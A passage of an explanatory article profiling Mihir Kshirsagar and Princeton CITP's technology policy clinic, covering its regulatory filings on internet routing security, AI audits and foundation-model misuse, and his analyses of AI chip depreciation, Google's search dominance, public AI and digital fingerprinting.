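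The brief formally supported neither party, according to the court docket on CertPool. It was less neutral in substance, because Brazzell and Kshirsagar emphasized a danger that came from the reading that favored Google. It was one of more than 70 amicus briefs. EPIC, Kshirsagar's former employer, sided with the family, and the Wikimedia Foundation sided with Google.

In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, decided on May 18, 2023, the justices declined to interpret Section 230 because the family seemed to have little or no valid claim even if it did not protect Google. They had rejected nearly identical claims under the antiterrorism law the same day in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. They sent *Gonzalez* back to the Ninth Circuit without ruling on the clinic's argument.

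### The comments on internet routing

Kshirsagar had worked on a more technical filing in April 2022, after the FCC asked in March how to make internet routing more secure. He signed the filing, *In the Matter of Secure Internet Routing* (2022), with Princeton professors Prateek Mittal and Jennifer Rexford, Princeton research engineer Henry Birge-Lee, and Nick Feamster of the University of Chicago.

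The internet consists of many separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbors which addresses they can reach. The protocol has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. A network can therefore announce someone else's addresses, by accident or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for them.

In the main defense, the owner of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce them, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the record. This achieves little if nobody checks the records or if most addresses have none, so each network has a reason to wait for the others. The five signatories asked the FCC for incentives and mandates to break the deadlock.

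Even with universal adoption, an attacker could announce a false route that appears to end in the right place, because the records confirm only which network a route should end at. The signatories therefore also wanted protection elsewhere, including at the companies that issue the security certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. An attacker who diverts a site's traffic can trick such a company into issuing a certificate for that site. One remedy is for the company to check from several places on the internet at once who controls the site, since a diversion may not affect all of them.

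The signatories were frank about the obstacles:

- The FCC's legal power to act was in dispute, and they took no position on it. It probably could not regulate browser developers or certificate companies in any case.
- Much of the routing system is outside the United States.
- Some small and medium-sized firms might refuse to take part.
- An attacker could take over a trusted network and misuse its position.

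About 40 organizations responded to the FCC. The law firm Wiley concluded in *Tech Stakeholders Help FCC Consider Internet Security* that the responses suggested the agency should "go slow" on regulation, so the Princeton group was asking for more than many others wanted. Birge-Lee, Mittal, Rexford, Kshirsagar and three other researchers later returned to the certificate problem in a workshop report, which CITP dates to December 2023.

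### How the clinic has changed

The clinic now gets some of its staff from the Emerging Scholars program, which takes researchers without graduate degrees. Nitya Nadgir joined CITP in 2023 on a two-year fellowship and has worked on India's digital identity system and AI. In the Huo Family Foundation's *In Conversation With…Nitya Nadgir, CITP Emerging Scholar at Princeton University* (2024), she credited the foundation's funding with making her mentorship possible. The foundation had given CITP $5,815,000 by then. Another scholar, Sophie Luskin, told CITP in her second year there that she worked mostly with Kshirsagar through the clinic.

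Much more of the clinic's work is about AI than in 2019, and state governments have become a more prominent audience. In 2026 CITP introduced its first Non-Resident Technology Fellows, six people with jobs elsewhere who offer technical expertise to state and local governments. CITP presents the fellowship as a program of the whole center rather than the clinic, but it fulfills part of the clinic's original plan to brief state and local policymakers as well as federal ones.

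Two of the fellows, Varun Gadh and Adam Pickersgill, had worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They wrote a briefing on digital fingerprinting with Kshirsagar, Stephanie T. Nguyen of Columbia Law School and Patrick Yurky of Georgetown. Companies that use fingerprinting identify a device almost uniquely by combining details such as its screen size, fonts and browser version. Deleting cookies doesn't prevent this, because the companies don't need to store anything on the device. People often don't know it is happening or have no way to opt out. The briefing is part of a series that explains technical subjects to regulators in plain language.

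## His work on AI and digital markets, and his present role

Kshirsagar still runs the clinic. He signed federal filings as its lead in 2023 and 2024, and biographies from October 2025 onward list him as its director, which is probably a new title for the same job. According to Lawfare, a site about law and national security, his research covers digital markets and digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems built to serve the public, such as payment or identity networks.

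At Princeton, Kshirsagar teaches through the clinic, though his university page lists no current course. On that page, he describes the clinic's purpose as training "public-spirited technologists". CITP lists the AI Policy Precepts, a nonpartisan program on the technology behind federal AI policy, among the clinic's activities.

His other listed positions are less certain. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, still listed Kshirsagar as a lecturer in November 2026, but his course there, Accountable AI, appears only under past courses, so he may not be teaching it now. Silicon Flatirons lists him as a board member of State Center, a separate organization, but the biography beside that listing is years old, so the board seat may also be out of date.

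### Advice to federal agencies on AI

Kshirsagar has been commenting on federal AI policy since at least September 2021, usually with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student. Their early filings were about government support for AI research. From 2023 they also wrote about how to check AI systems and prevent their misuse.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications policy. In 2023 it asked what rules or practices would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. It received nearly 1,500 comments, according to CITP. Kshirsagar and eight others at CITP (2023) submitted their comment on June 12.

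The nine started with the word "audit", which has a settled meaning in finance: a standards body writes the rules, and an independent firm checks a company's accounts against them. In AI, people were using the word for many different exercises. They asked NTIA to support a body that would set standards for AI audits, adapted to each sector. They also wanted certified researchers to be able to query a company's system and study the answers.

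Their most useful point was that auditors should ask whether a system works at all. Many existing assessments tested for bias, but a tool that predicts people's futures can treat every group alike and still be useless. Predictive policing, the subject of an essay by Kshirsagar, shows how inaccurate such predictions can be. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that software sold to the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, was right less than 1 percent of the time. Test results can also overstate a system's accuracy if its developers test it on examples from its training data. CITP researchers had found that this error, called data leakage, affected hundreds of scientific papers.

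The comment is less specific about who would make private companies submit to audits. The strongest means of requiring them that it offers is government purchasing, since agencies could require an outside assessment of any AI system they buy.

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published draft guidelines on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) describes them as voluntary practices to stop people from using the models to cause deliberate harm. The institute asked for comments, and Kapoor, Kshirsagar, Narayanan and Benedikt Ströbl, another doctoral student, replied for CITP (2024) that September. They recommended three changes:

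- Developers should test AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, as well as models on their own. An agent that finds a software flaw and exploits it poses a different danger from a model that writes about hacking.
- Developers should help defend the places where attacks would land. They could, for example, give makers of critical software early access to a new model so that they can find their own flaws first.
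- Decisions about releasing a model should depend on its **marginal risk**, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

The advice on agents has held up well, since people now routinely use AI models as agents. Marginal risk is harder to apply. If ten successive models each raise the risk 5 percent above its previous level, every increase looks minor, but the total risk rises by 63 percent. The four recommended updating the comparison as new models came out, which could hide this kind of increase. They also recommended comparing AI with older, non-AI methods, which would partly solve the problem.

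The institute released a second draft in January 2025. It had more guidance for companies across the AI supply chain, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). This change is consistent with the Princeton advice about defenses, but other groups had also commented, so it can't be credited to Princeton alone.

The 2025 submission was about research money. The federal government was rewriting its national plan for AI research and development, which, as ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts, dates from the Obama administration. Kshirsagar had commented on an earlier update in 2022. This time more than 12,000 comments came in. He summarized the one from CITP and Princeton's AI Lab in CITP's *Why Should the National R&D Strategy Prioritize Diffusion Over Innovation?*

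Diffusion here means the spread of an invented technology through the economy. The Princeton researchers argued that countries often gain more from adopting a technology well than from inventing it. They gave the example of electricity, which brought factories no productivity gains for 40 years after the invention of the dynamo because factories first had to redesign how they worked. They therefore wanted more federal money for AI training, digitized government services, energy infrastructure and careful trials of AI in government.

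They also asked for computing power for university research on open models, which outsiders can inspect and run, and for long-term studies of how AI changes jobs. They preferred AI that helps workers to AI that replaces them. Their last request, for more basic research at universities, fits awkwardly with the headline because basic research is closer to innovation than to diffusion. They also worked at a university, which could have benefited from the funding.

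### Who benefits from the AI building boom

Later in 2025, Kshirsagar wrote about the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were spending on AI data centers. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* compared this spending with the booms in railroads, electricity and telecommunications. Investors lost fortunes in all of them, but the public kept the infrastructure. Track laid in the 1880s was still viable in the 1920s, and much of the fiber-optic cable from the 1990s is still in use.

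The owners also couldn't keep most of the gains. A railroad charged by weight and distance, couldn't easily tell which farms were most profitable, and faced high barriers to entering farming. When access to distant markets made farms more productive, the farmers benefited.

Kshirsagar argued that AI may turn out differently. Its chips go out of date so fast that a bankrupt data center full of them would be of little use to a new competitor. The big cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google, also have more ways to take the gains for themselves. They charge customers for each use without a regulator capping the price, they can see which customers' products are becoming popular, and they already sell competing software.

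This account explains well why the earlier booms left so much behind, but parts of it support a less gloomy conclusion. The limits on railroads came largely from regulation, which became effective only about two decades after Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. Congress could also regulate AI companies late. Chips are only part of the spending. In an earlier post, Kshirsagar cited a McKinsey projection that 25 percent would go to power and cooling and 15 percent to construction. Buildings and power connections can outlast several generations of chips, and a new owner could use them.

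He thought open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offered the best hope for wider benefits. They might survive a crash even if the chips lost their value. He wanted the government to support them with public computing power and rules that let competing systems work together.

### How long AI chips last

The argument about the boom depends heavily on how long a chip lasts. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar put this at one to three years, because chips wear out and better ones keep arriving. But companies were spreading the cost over five or six years in their accounts, a practice called **depreciation**.

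As an illustration, $60 billion of chips costs $10 billion a year over six years and $20 billion a year over three. The total is the same, but with the longer schedule the company reports $10 billion more profit in each of the first three years. If it buys another $60 billion of chips every year, the difference grows and then disappears:

| Year | Annual cost over three years | Annual cost over six years | Difference |
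|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 | $60 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 5 | $60 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 | $60 billion | $60 billion | None |

Kshirsagar expected reported costs to look too low for roughly three to six years, and he thought the difference worked as a subsidy. Microsoft could supply computing cheaply to its partner OpenAI, and OpenAI could offer low prices to business customers. By the time the real costs appeared in Microsoft's accounts, those customers would have built their systems around OpenAI and find it expensive to leave. He proposed that AI projects with government support disclose realistic estimates of how long their chips will remain useful, and he proposed common technical standards to make switching easier.

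"Subsidy" seems too strong. Depreciation doesn't move cash, and the company in the illustration pays $60 billion every year under either schedule. The longer schedule helps it only if investors or lenders trust the reported profits and overlook the spending, which public companies also disclose. Kshirsagar argued that higher reported profits attract cheaper capital, but he didn't measure the effect.

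He also wrote that AI models appeared to have stopped improving much, which has proved wrong. But he had considered that if models kept improving, the largest companies would stay ahead because they could afford to train the best ones. His concern about concentration therefore still applies, though it depends less on the accounting.

The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, also doubted the accounts. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro thought such fears were overstated. Kshirsagar told reporters that the six-year assumption was "hard to sustain", according to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*.

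The evidence on physical wear is mostly against his estimate that heavily used chips last one to two years, which came from an unnamed Google architect. The software engineer Sean Goedecke pointed to data from one large computing system in which more than 95 percent of the properly cooled chips survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from just over 60 percent to above 90 percent, depending on where the chips sat. Newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster, so these data are only indirect evidence about them.

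Obsolescence is a better argument for a short chip life. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at five recent chip designs and found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and its last use in training a leading model. A company that buys a chip a year after release would get about three years of such training from it. But the chip can then do less demanding jobs, especially inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions).

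Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, cited those later jobs in its defense. It argued that older chips have a healthy resale market among buyers who use them for inference and scientific computing. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, also said that chips shipped six years earlier were still fully used, according to a CNN story, *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025).

In CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), Kshirsagar accepted the logic but doubted that the market for old chips was big enough. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data center equipment a year, far more than buyers of old chips could absorb, and many businesses rent computing power instead of owning it. New generations also arrive every 12 to 18 months and do more work for the same electricity. His strongest point is that if a data center can't get more power, its owner may do better to replace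 old chips even if they still work.

His evidence from rental prices is weaker. The hourly rent for an H100, one of Nvidia's leading chips, had fallen from more than $8 to about $2.10 by December 2025. An A100, the generation before, rented for $1.35. He concluded that owners were earning little more than their running costs. But the A100 came out in 2020 and, by his figures, cost roughly $10,000, about a third of the H100's $30,000. Rented around the clock at $1.35 an hour, it would bring in about $11,800 a year. The real income would be lower because chips sit idle at times and owners also pay for servers, buildings and staff, though electricity probably costs less than 15 cents an hour. The fact that a five-year-old chip can still earn this much supports Nvidia's case.

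One to three years therefore looks too short as a general estimate, but six years is still unproven for the much larger numbers of chips that companies have bought since 2023. A company that bought an H100 in 2024 and spread the cost over six years is counting on it until 2030, and no one can tell for certain from rents in December 2025 what it will earn by then. Even if the chips last, the industry has to pay for the next ones. In the CNN story, Kshirsagar asked "Where's the revenue going to come in" to rebuild on that scale.

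### Google and the AI startups

Kshirsagar used Google's search business in his chip posts as evidence that customers stay with a product even when switching takes a few clicks. He examined the antitrust case over that business in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled that Google unlawfully kept its search monopoly through contracts that made it the exclusive default on browsers and phones. In 2025 Mehta banned the exclusivity and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He rejected the Justice Department's proposals to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android system, and he let it keep paying for default placement. Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for that placement.

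Mehta was cautious partly because he expected AI companies to compete with Google. In *Will GenAI Break Google's Dominance in Search*, Kshirsagar (2025) thought this unlikely and described six barriers those companies face.

Scale was the most basic barrier. Training a leading model cost $100 million to $1 billion, and startups depended on large cloud companies for chips and data centers. Three more barriers made it hard to reach users. Startups could not outbid Google for default placement, evidence at trial showed that 95 percent of users never change their defaults, and Google could build its Gemini assistant into Chrome, Gmail and Android. A startup such as Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had to persuade people to find a separate app and remember to use it.

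The last two barriers were data and content. Google learns continuously from billions of daily searches, while Mehta's order would give competitors only a snapshot. Publishers rely on Google for visitors, which a startup can't send them, so they have reason to accept less money from Google when they license their articles for AI.

The analysis is weakest on how AI companies reach users. Kshirsagar put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 200 million, but OpenAI had announced over 800 million that same month. So an AI company can reach hundreds of millions of people without being the default on most phones. But OpenAI had Microsoft's money and data centers, as Kshirsagar stressed, so its success doesn't show that a smaller company could do the same.

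He has been more accurate about Google. Its search revenue rose 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*, and it was placing advertisements inside its AI answers. The spread of chatbots does not seem to have hurt Google's main business. Revenue is an imperfect measure of competition, however, because Google could earn more from each search while losing some searches to competitors.

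Mehta's remedies run for six years. Kshirsagar proposed judging them over that time by whether startups without a big cloud partner gain users and whether the shared data lets competitors match Google's quality.

### Public AI, payments and online tracking

Some of his recent work is for governments that want to use or build technology themselves. In June 2025, CITP and several other organizations held a conference at Princeton on "public AI", AI systems designed from the start to be accountable to the public. More than 120 people took part. According to Mercer Times' *AI leaders discuss public service improvements at Princeton University*, they included AI leaders from 25 states and New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy.

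Kshirsagar wrote the conference report with Sophie Luskin, one of the clinic's Emerging Scholars. He summarized the choices facing states in *The Promise of "Public AI"*. A state can run small pilots or commit money for years. It can start with internal paperwork, where mistakes attract less attention, or with services that residents use directly. It can also adopt AI quickly under a few basic rules or first build up the staff and expertise to supervise it. He left these choices to each state but advised officials to admit publicly what AI can't do, because the public already distrusts government. He later discussed the subject with Beth Noveck in the last session of an online series, according to Darwin's *Public AI Isn't a Destination, It's a Stack*.

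As part of his work on digital public infrastructure, Kshirsagar joined Jeremy McKey and Felix Chen in announcing a workshop in Cape Town on November 5, 2025, about the trade-offs governments face when they design national payment systems. CITP planned it with AfricaNenda, an organization that works on digital payments in Africa, and Princeton's center for the study of India. The announcement predates the event and doesn't include results.

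The February 2026 briefing on digital fingerprinting was again about consumer protection. Georgetown Law's *Digital Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that browsers and phones have made older tracking methods harder to use. Safari, for example, has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020. Google once said fingerprinting subverted user choice, but in December 2024 it reversed its ban on the practice in its advertising products.

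In *New Technical Briefing*, Nguyen and Kshirsagar drew regulators' attention to "identifier bridging", in which a company links a device's fingerprint to something more permanent, usually a scrambled version of a person's login email address. The company can then keep adding to that person's profile even if they browse privately or hide their location. Someone who taps "Ask App Not to Track" may reasonably think the tracking has stopped when it hasn't.

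Fingerprinting also helps companies detect fraud, which makes a simple ban difficult. Nguyen and Kshirsagar warned that a company could collect data for security and then use it for advertising or to charge people different prices. The briefing ends with questions regulators could ask companies about their practices.
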